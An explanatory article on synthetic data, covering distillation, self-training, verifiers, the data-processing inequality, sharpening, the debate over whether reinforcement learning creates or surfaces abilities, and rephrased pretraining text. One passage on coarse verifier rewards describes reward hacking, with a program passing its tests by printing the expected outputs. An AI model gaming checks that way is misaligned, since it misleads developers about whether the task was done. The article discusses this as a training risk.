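# AI systems that produce training data for other AI systems, and whether capability compounds

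## What does it mean for one AI system to train another?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by adjusting itself to examples. In the technology's early years, people wrote nearly all of those examples. Developers now have existing models write a growing share of them, and also use models to grade answers, filter documents and build the practice tasks on which newer models learn to act. This material is usually called synthetic data. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, defines it as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model, a definition he calls very broad. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses an even broader definition that includes preferences, rewards and the verdicts of automatic checkers. The broader definition is more useful because a model that only grades answers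 can change what another model learns without writing any of its training text.

Saying that one AI system "trains" another is shorthand. The first model supplies material, and an ordinary training program uses it to train the second. People nearly always start the process, choose the goal and pay for the computing. Ari Morcos, who runs the data company DatologyAI, argues in the WBUR radio programme *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* that a synthetic data point helps so long as it reflects the underlying reality. If the material does help, the improved model might produce better material and make further improvement possible, or the gain might be a one-off.

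### What a training example looks like

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numerical settings that run from millions to over a trillion. Training changes them a little at a time. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers collect trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training pushes up as

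L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the parameters. In words: make the token that really came next more probable. An example at this stage is simply a stretch of text. The text carries its own answers, so nobody has to label it, and a page that a model wrote fits into the pile exactly as a page from a person does.

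Pretraining produces a program that continues text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into one that follows instructions, reasons and acts. Post-training starts with fine-tuning on examples. Each example pairs a request, such as one to summarise a letter in two sentences, with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response from the request. These datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while van Duijn and colleagues say fine-tuning for a new task takes minutes to hours.

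In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn more reward. When quality is a matter of taste, a training example is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these labels and use its predictions as the reward. When there is a right answer, as in mathematics or programming, an example is just a problem and a verifier (any check that separates good outputs from bad), with no sample answer to copy. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts, the verifier gives each a reward of +1 or −1, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is −0.5. Training then makes the two successes, which are 1.5 above average, more likely, and the six failures, which are 0.5 below, less likely.

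A model can therefore contribute to another model's training in several forms: pages, answers, marks, problems or checks.

### Five routes from one model's output to another's training

In the simplest case, called distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes answers that are used to train a weaker one (the student). In the strict sense, distillation means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models usually release only the text, so distilling those models means ordinary fine-tuning on their answers. Stanford trained Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, this way on about 52,000 prompts with answers from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. Distillation mostly narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models, so it can spread a capability widely and cheaply without improving the best model.

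In self-training, the teacher and student are the same model, which learns from a selection of its own outputs. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a model on a small set of seed examples. The model then wrote instructions that documents from the web could answer, and picked out the best pairs of instruction and document. The researchers fine-tuned on those pairs and ran the procedure a second time. The resulting model beat every other model on the Alpaca leaderboard that was built on LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, and did not use distilled data. However, two iterations are too few to show a trend, and people had written the answers, so the model supplied only the instructions and the selection.

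A model can also write training data for its successor. Here the student is meant to end up stronger than the teacher, unlike in distillation as most people use the word. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that OpenAI had used its earlier reasoning model o3 to produce a synthetic curriculum that taught GPT-5 complex topics, according to a machine transcript on the note-taking site Coconote. He said this interaction between generations of models foreshadowed a loop of recursive self-improvement. That is a large claim, and he gave no figure for how much of GPT-5's improvement came from the curriculum.

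Other disclosures confirm the practice but do not give its scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two 2026 models, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also discloses that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside assessment of that summary, criticizes it for not listing the models that generated the data. Without such a list, nobody outside the company can tell whether synthetic data came from a predecessor model or from a small tool, such as the speech-to-text models that also appear among the sources.

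Other models create tasks rather than answers. This matters most for training agents, which are models that take actions through software tools over many steps. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, one model invents a user who wants to know the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella, along with a forecasting tool and a correct answer. A second model calls the tool, reads a simulated forecast of rain on Saturday and sun on Sunday, and replies. A verifier checks that the call was well-formed and that the reply agrees with the forecast, and the pipeline keeps only records that pass. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory, and the simulated software setting, including its tools and checks, is called an environment. Models that grade answers also belong in this category, and their use has spread largely because they are cheaper than human graders. Lambert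 estimates that one human preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and one from a model less than a cent.

Model-generated text can also enter training data by accident. Developers who crawl the web collect pages that other people generated with chatbots, and Morcos distinguishes this accidental synthetic data from the high-quality kind that developers make on purpose. Similarly, a contractor paid to write answers from scratch can paste in a chatbot's reply, which then enters the dataset labeled as human-written. In both cases, nobody chose the model that produced the text, and the developer may not know that a model was involved.

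The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers in language processing trained programs on a few hand-labelled examples, let them label more text, and retrained them on the labels that looked most certain. David Yarowsky's 1995 work on words with several senses is a classic case. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, which was possible because the rules determine who has won. *Self-Instruct* (2022) applied the approach to instruction-following. A pretrained model generates tasks with answers, filters remove the poor ones, and the same model trains on the rest. People supplied only 175 starting instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*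 (2023). Alpaca used the same method, but with a different, stronger model generating the data. Lambert holds that synthetic data only worked in post-training once GPT-4-class models arrived. This is plausible for data good enough to train leading models, but it can't be true of every use, since Alpaca's teacher was an earlier model. By his approximate figures, datasets have grown from Alpaca's 10 million tokens to 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset.

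### The loop, and the people in it

All the deliberate routes fit one cycle:

generate → select → mix with human data → train → generate again with the new model

Van Duijn and colleagues describe nearly the same loop. A generator, which may be one model or several with different roles, turns a small seed of real data into a large raw pool. Filters and scores then cut the pool down, and a verifier is used at this stage. Training on the remaining data produces a new model, which can serve as the generator for the next round after it is evaluated. Mixing in human data is the standard guard against model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality when successive models learn from earlier models' output.

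Software now handles much of a single turn. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Hive, a component in which an orchestrating program sends work to generators and judges over several rounds, and gates drop weak outputs. An engineer can try a different pipeline by editing a configuration file, but still has to decide what the pipeline should aim for. Two of the aims, staying faithful to the source material and making the examples varied enough, are in tension.

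People also write the seed examples, and they sometimes filter or relabel what the generator produces. For the WANLI dataset, a model proposed difficult language problems and human annotators corrected them. People also define what counts as good. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's staff said they had asked users about their frustrations with coding tools, condensed the answers into a few personality traits, and written a grading guide, or rubric, based on those traits. To judge the look of web pages, they compared versions of the model side by side until they could no longer tell which was better, then brought in professional designers to teach them.

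How much human input remains varies by stage. In Lambert's account, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for instruction examples. The picture is mixed for preference data, and the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Benchmarks still need people to anchor them. In general, he sees human curation as setting the frontier and starting the process, which synthetic data then scales up.

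*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of self-improvement. The loop must run without continuing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on earlier results and amplify them. Separate teachers and verifiers are allowed if they run automatically. The process OpenAI describes for GPT-5 does not meet the first condition because it involved staff-written rubrics and visiting designers. Whether any real system meets the second condition has to be measured.

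Yang and colleagues also look ahead to models that manage their own development as engineers would. This overlaps with the data loop but differs from it, because a model can improve its successor without supplying any data, for example by writing faster training code or designing an experiment that leads to a better architecture. One way to separate the two is to imagine removing all model-made text, grades and tasks from the training set. Any improvement that remained would have come from something other than the data loop. In practice the two mix, since an agent may write the code for a data pipeline whose output trains the next model. A laboratory that reports faster progress may owe it to AI-written code, synthetic data or both.

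### When gains compound

Improvement compounds when the gain from one round enables further gains in later rounds. The strength of this effect can vary widely. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or 10n when r is 1.

| Rounds completed | Each gain half the last (r = 0.5) | Equal gains (r = 1) | Each gain a fifth larger (r = 1.2) |
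|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 259.6 |

When r is one half, each gain is half the one before, and the total approaches 20 but never passes it, however many rounds are run. Growth is steady if the gains are equal and accelerates if they increase, and acceleration is what people usually mean by an AI system that improves itself. After two rounds, though, the total is 20 with steady growth and 22 with acceleration, a difference that ordinary noise in an evaluation could hide.

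The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether capability is compounding. A developer who adds fresh human data and more computing every year could see equal gains with no compounding, because each year's gain would have happened without the previous one. A developer could test for compounding by running the second round twice, once with the improved model as generator and once with the original, while keeping the number of examples and the amount of computing the same. If the improved generator adds 5 points and the original also adds 5, nothing has compounded. If the original adds only 1, the other 4 points depended on the first round.

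Most results in this field are percentages on a benchmark, and a scale that stops at 100 distorts all of these patterns. At the GPT-5 launch, an OpenAI researcher reported that GPT-5 scored 97% on a test of telephone-company support tasks, where no model had scored above 49% two months earlier. The next model can gain at most 3 points on that test, however capable it is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the same event that when scores move between 98% and 99%, something else has to capture how good a model is. Yet a step from 98% to 99% halves the errors, which may matter a great deal to someone who relies on the answers.

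The distortion also occurs at the bottom of the scale. Suppose a model starts at 1% and its odds of success double every round. Its scores after each round are roughly 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91%. The gains grow to 17 points in the seventh round and shrink to 7 by the tenth. Although the odds grow at a constant rate, an observer would report acceleration from the first five rounds alone and a plateau from the last five alone.

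Van Duijn and colleagues warn that synthetic data can also inflate benchmark scores. A generator may have memorised benchmark questions during pretraining and may reproduce or paraphrase them in the examples it writes, which would raise the student's score without a matching rise in ability. A measure with no ceiling, such as the amount of computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, avoids the compression of scores near 100%, but leaked questions can distort it too if that level is a benchmark score.

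## How can a model learn anything new from model output?

Training on model output often works, even though model-written text by itself provides no fresh observation of the world. It works partly because most successful pipelines bring in information from outside the model, and partly because a model can contain information that it can't readily use. Neither explanation contradicts the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe.

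### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a closed room. The result is one bit of information. A witness who reports it correctly 90% of the time passes on about 0.53 bits. If a clerk then copies the report and also makes a mistake 10% of the time, the copy agrees with the coin 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. Even if the clerk writes a thousand copies in different wordings, together they can't carry more information about the coin than the witness's 0.53 bits.

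Training a model has the same structure. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* writes X for the part of the world that a task depends on, D for the training data and Z for the trained model. If training draws on nothing except D and random numbers, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; D), the mutual information, is the number of bits that D reveals about X. The proof counts in two ways what the data and the model together reveal:

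I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information about X that the model would add for someone who already had the data. It is zero, because everything the model contains about X came from D. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

In self-training, the model from round t writes the data for round t + 1. The same reasoning gives I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ), so each round can at best preserve the information about X. Finite samples and imperfect training usually lose some of it, so the paper treats model collapse as the expected result when no outside signal enters.

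### Information from outside the loop

Most pipelines that work do have an outside signal, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests. If S stands for that signal, the bound becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The new term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. A unit test can add information because a computer runs the program, and the result may differ from what the model predicted. The formula only sets an upper limit, so a good signal makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

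A teacher model can also be an outside signal. It may have trained on documents that the student never saw, or have learned more from the same documents. The student then gains information that the teacher already had.

The training signal has to stay independent of the model it trains. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a judge model that inferred from a conversation what the user wanted, then decided whether a reply complied. The judge trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. Although the replies stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. The paper gives no figures for this example, but it shows how a judge can drift when nothing independent corrects its verdicts.

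A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but the same paper argues that such coarse signals are efficient. They treat all correct answers as equal, so the model learns to be correct without also learning one writer's phrasing. Treating all passing answers as equal also leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. If a program can pass its tests by printing the expected outputs, training will reinforce that trick, which may be easier to learn than programming.

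### Selecting from many attempts

A verifier needs a range of attempts to choose from, which random sampling provides. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent attempts will be right about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). An accurate verifier can pick out a right attempt, adding information about which output to keep. After training on that attempt, the model often reaches a solution it previously seldom found in a single try. The method weakens quickly as problems get harder. At a success rate of one in 1,000, 64 attempts contain a right answer only about 6% of the time.

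Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. From 1,000 attempts by a model that is right 20% of the time, the verifier keeps 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 70% of the kept answers are right. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the same verifier keeps 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% are right.

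| Model's accuracy before filtering | Share of kept answers that are right, if 10% of wrong answers pass | The same, if 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 32% |

On a hard problem nearly every attempt is wrong, so the wrong answers a verifier passes soon outnumber the right ones. The verifier's false-pass rate therefore matters most. At 2% accuracy, a verifier that caught every right answer but still passed 10% of wrong ones would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from 16% to 17%, while cutting false passes to 1% raises it to 66%. A grading model that works well on routine exercises can therefore fill a dataset with errors when a developer uses it on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where new training data would be most useful. Proof checkers work much better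 on such problems because they almost never accept a wrong proof.

A student that matched even a dataset that is 16% right would be eight times as accurate as a model that is 2% right. Whether a second round helps depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. If they are random, filtering the new model's answers raises the share of correct answers from 16% to about 65%. If the verifier always passes the same kind of wrong answer, the second round changes nothing, because the student has already learned to write only answers that pass. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* draws the same distinction between random disagreements, which tend to cancel out over training, and systematic bias, which builds up.

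### When checking is easier than answering

Without an outside verifier, a developer can have the model check its own answers. This helps only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this condition into a quantity they can measure, the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that checks them, and J(f) the average score of f's answers, which is simply accuracy when each answer is right or wrong. Let f[g] be the mix of answers that remains after g's verdicts decide which to keep. Then

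gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

For the verifier above that passes 10% of wrong answers, the gap is about 50 points when the model starts at 20% accuracy and 14 points when it starts at 2%. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement.

The researchers measured the gap before any training. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers and checked each one once. The check was either the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score with written reasons, or a knockout tournament between answers. The researchers used the known solutions only to calculate accuracy before and after filtering. Measuring the gap this way separates better judgement from side effects of training. When they later trained two mid-sized models, accuracy rose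 by more than the gap predicted, and the extra gain came from the models learning the answer format that the benchmark required.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right, but their gap was zero or negative with nearly every type of check. With the more reliable types, the relative gap grew steadily as pretraining compute increased. A stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its errors were harder to spot. These results compare models with different pretraining. When Song and colleagues had a single model repeat the cycle, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

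On some tasks, a model gains almost nothing from checking its own answers. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and checking its answers added less than a third of a percentage point. A model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest model in the Qwen-2 family benefited. Filtering its answers by its own checks raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. It was surprising that the smaller models didn't improve, because checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku. Whether or not that explanation is right, the result shows that a task can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

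### Information that a model can't readily use

The sudoku model checked its own grids and received no outside information, yet its share of right answers nearly tripled. This result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, although the two seem to conflict, because the inequality ignores how much computation is needed.

Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone and would gain nothing from practice games. A player with limited time learns a great deal from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this point with AlphaZero, which, like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and came to play better than any human. Because the rules and the learning procedure are short, the large trained network has learned almost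 nothing by the classical measures. The paper proposes another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, which explains how synthetic data can be useful. But epiplexity does not measure whether that structure helps with a given task, so it does not predict which data will be useful.

In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) found a similar effect with ordinary documents. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rephrase a small collection of texts, then trained the same model on its rephrasings. Accuracy on questions about those texts rose by up to 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the originals. A faithful rephrasing contains no new facts, so the gain must have come from presenting the same facts in forms the model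 could absorb. On anatomy questions, however, training on rephrased textbooks raised accuracy by at most 3.0%, while placing relevant textbook passages in the prompt raised it by 12.6%.

Kotha and colleagues also tried better generators. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with one of 70 billion added only 1.2%, and training the generator on the documents first made no clear difference. This is evidence against compounding, at least through rephrasing.

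### Sharpening

Usable information can also be hidden in a model's own probabilities, because the most likely first token doesn't always lead to the most likely whole answer. Suppose a model starts with "So" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between ten answers, so each has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it starts with "Let" and then gives one particular answer 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with "So" and produces an answer with a probability of 6%. Scoring whole answers by their probability would find the 36% answer.

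Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build an account of self-training on this asymmetry. They use the word sharpening for any process that moves a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. For a prompt x, the sharpened model should return the answer y with the largest self-reward r(y | x), a score that comes from the model alone. In the simplest version,

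r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. Finding the highest-scoring answer can be intractable, but scoring any one answer is easy. One practical method is to sample N answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune on the kept answers. Training adds no information in this case. It makes the model produce at once what it previously had to search for.

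With 50 samples per prompt, this training raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% over its greedy answers on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The gain was 12% on a logic test and under 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, since Huang and colleagues chose pairs of models and tasks that had already looked promising and reported the best point of each training run. In some other tests, choosing answers by probability favoured short ones with too little reasoning, and accuracy fell.

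Sharpening depends on how often the model already produces the answer it ranks highest. If that probability is p, it takes about 1/p samples on average to see the answer once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow with the average of 1/p, although methods that explore deliberately can sometimes need fewer. If the highest-ranked answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model repeat the mistake more reliably. The original model determines which answers count as best, so the total gain has a limit that more rounds can't exceed unless something from outside changes the ranking.

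### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or surface them?

Reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier brings in outside information, so the inequality allows for new abilities. Researchers disagree about whether these appear in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) should match the trained model's score when k is large enough.

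A trained model can outscore its base model when each gets one try per problem, but fall behind when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the rate to 90% on the first but cuts it to zero on the second. With one try, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 tries, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%.

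Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen and Llama families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. The trained models' solutions also fell within the range of what the base models already produced. Distillation, however, widened the range of problems a model could solve, as one would expect if the teacher supplies something the student lacks.

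With 128 tries, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and guesses rarely pass a full set of unit tests.

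*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might stall at this boundary. When training compares each attempt with its group's average, a problem has no effect on the model if every attempt fails. At a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time, so the model learns least from the problems that would extend its range.

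Some replies to Yue and colleagues judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and find that reinforcement learning does improve the reasoning. Cai and colleagues summarise another reply, represented by the 2025 project ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), as the view that longer and carefully controlled training can move the boundary. Their own method adds a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems it had solved only rarely and ten it had failed in all 256 tries, then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

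This result supports the original diagnosis more than refutes it, because the decisive ingredient came from a teacher. Guessing can also inflate the measure, because two of the three test sets come from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In mid-2026, the evidence on ordinary training of small open models thus favoured surfacing, while the effect of much longer training remained in dispute. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training, or practice over many steps in an environment, might get past the boundary.

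The dispute also depends on what counts as having an ability. A solution that appears once in 1,000 tries is within a model's range but has little practical value. Greater reliability can make new tasks possible. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% raises that of the whole task to about 90%. Training that only brings out existing skills could therefore turn a model that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually completes them.

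### Training on unfiltered output

Some gains appear even when the reward carries no information. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Shao and colleagues in which random or incorrect rewards greatly improved a Qwen mathematics model, but not Llama or OLMo models. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the Qwen model presumably already had the skill.

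One experiment removed rewards, prompts and quality filters. A base model received only the marker that opens a text, wrote whatever came next, and then trained on about 5 million tokens of the result. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection gave no gain on school mathematics and made the model worse at code. One of the mathematics gains from self-generated text peaked early and then faded, so a developer would have to know when to stop training. Using a benchmark to decide that would introduce an outside signal. A Llama model with a billion parameters improved only on multiple-choice comprehension and got worse at code.

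Alemohammad and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis they call latent capability resurfacing: pretraining leaves a model with abilities that its normal behaviour doesn't fully express, and even a weak training signal can bring them out if the text suits the model. This conflicts with the claim in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that synthetic data helps only when an outside signal enters the loop. The paper's theorem rules out a gain in information without such a signal, but a model can score higher on a test without gaining information.

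Another possible explanation is that the model was rehearsing memorised text. The researchers tested this by repeating the procedure on Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public. Rehearsal should have raised both the score on a science benchmark and the number of text passages that an extraction test could recover word for word. In the larger model, the score rose by about 2.5 points, but the number of recoverable passages fell from about 540 to 34.

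The small Qwen model's own output was its best training text. Text from a larger model of the same generation ranked second, text from a newer and more capable Qwen model ranked third, and text from the Llama model often did harm. Neither the text's similarity to the benchmark questions nor the average probability that the student, the model being trained, gave to the text explained this order. The researchers attribute the order to compatibility between source and student, but they did not measure compatibility directly. The comparisons also covered only students with at most a billion parameters.

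## How is model-written text used in pretraining?

Developers add model-written text to pretraining mainly because good human text is running short. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two leading collections of high-quality web pages, contain about 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion unique tokens. Both owe their quality to filters that discard around 90% of the text. A developer who wants a long training run therefore has to repeat good pages, accept worse ones or make new text.

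Model-written text can add both quantity and styles that web text lacks. Repeating existing text can make up for a shortage only up to a point. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as fresh text, while returns fell rapidly after about forty. Repetition also can't add missing styles. People mostly use language models in conversation, yet *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational.

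### Rewriting web pages

The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing page. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) established this method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They split pages into passages of at most 300 tokens, because longer ones often lost information when rewritten. Mistral-7B, an openly available model, then rewrote the passages in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They trained small models on equal parts original and rewritten text.

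In their main experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 85 billion tokens of web text averaged 47.4% on eight tests of general understanding. A model trained on twice as much web text scored 47.3%, while one trained on the original 85 billion tokens plus rephrasings of them scored 49.4%. About two fifths of the gain from rephrasing came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rephrased the text, in which case part of the gain was distillation. They still conclude that rephrasing speeds up learning without adding new knowledge.

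The reported speed-up of about threefold excludes the compute used to generate the text. Generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 to train one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. Rephrasing therefore saves compute only if the developer reuses the text for several models, trains a much larger model or finds a generator that needs less compute.

Rephrasing a web page can help a model learn more from the facts already on it. Suppose a cluttered page says, "The harbour clock is the work of Elena Marsh, a former shipwright, who finished it in 1887." One rephrasing drops the menus and adverts and starts with Marsh instead of the clock. Another turns the page into questions and answers, such as who made the clock and what Marsh made. A model trained only on the original practises predicting Marsh's name after a mention of the clock, but never the reverse.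 Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that models trained on "A is B" don't reliably learn "B is A". With all three versions, the model can learn the link in both directions and practise giving it as an answer. It also sees which details stay the same when the wording changes. Faithful rephrasings don't add facts missing from the page, such as when Marsh was born, and they repeat any errors, such as a wrong date for the clock.

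### Questions and answers at scale

Su and colleagues, at the chip maker Nvidia, used rephrasing to build a full-sized pretraining dataset. They first sorted web pages by quality. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrote the worst pages, about 400 billion tokens, in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise. To get more text from the best pages, about 450 billion tokens, the model also condensed them, extracted their facts as prose and as lists, and wrote questions about them. The best pages yielded 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens, more than three times their original length.

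Question-and-answer pairs made up the largest part, at about 500 billion tokens. The pipeline split each page into segments, and the model wrote yes/no, open and multiple-choice questions with answers taken from the text. The pipeline then shuffled the pairs and appended them to the segment. In pretraining, the student model processes the passage and then predicts the answers, so ordinary next-token prediction also trains reading comprehension.

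Synthetic text makes up 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens (30%), and about 45% of a smaller high-quality version. Few developers disclose such figures. *BeyondWeb* lists models whose developers report using rephrasing heavily or gaining from it, including Kimi K2 (a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5, but gives no token shares.

To isolate the effect of the synthetic text, Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The researchers suspect the rewriting introduced false information but did not check the rewritten pages for accuracy.

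In a longer run, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from the new dataset, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but by an average of only half a point across all ten tests. Better filtering of the human text may account for some of that average advantage.

### Varying the prompts

*BeyondWeb* comes from Morcos's company, DatologyAI, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its method starts from high-quality pages and varies format, tone and structure more than earlier methods did. The researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. When they used synthetic text, it made up 40% of the tokens, and ordinary web text made up the rest. The average score on 14 tests was 63.7% with BeyondWeb's text, 61.1% with the high-quality synthetic part of Nemotron-CC and 56.6% with web text alone. The paper doesn't describe the full method, so it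 is hard to tell which part produced the advantage.

In smaller experiments in the same paper, models trained on rephrased good pages scored 49.2%, and those trained on rephrased poor pages scored 48.6%, when the rest of the training text was the same. Variety mattered more as training went on. Models trained only on question-and-answer rephrasings improved early and then levelled off, while the advantage of the more varied text over web text kept growing in the 8-billion-parameter model.

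The paper also claims that synthetic text can overcome the "data wall", the limit set by the supply of human text. In one test, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text scored 46.2%, and one trained on half human text and half BeyondWeb text scored 50.4%. But the model that generated the BeyondWeb text had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens, and its rephrasings could have passed on some of that knowledge. The test therefore doesn't show that a fixed supply of human text could produce the same gain without this extra knowledge.

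### Textbooks written from scratch

A generator can also write new material from a topic or a few keywords, relying on what it learned in training. Microsoft's phi models popularized this approach in 2023. *BeyondWeb* reports that phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on a mix of synthetic and web text, outperformed models up to ten times their size.

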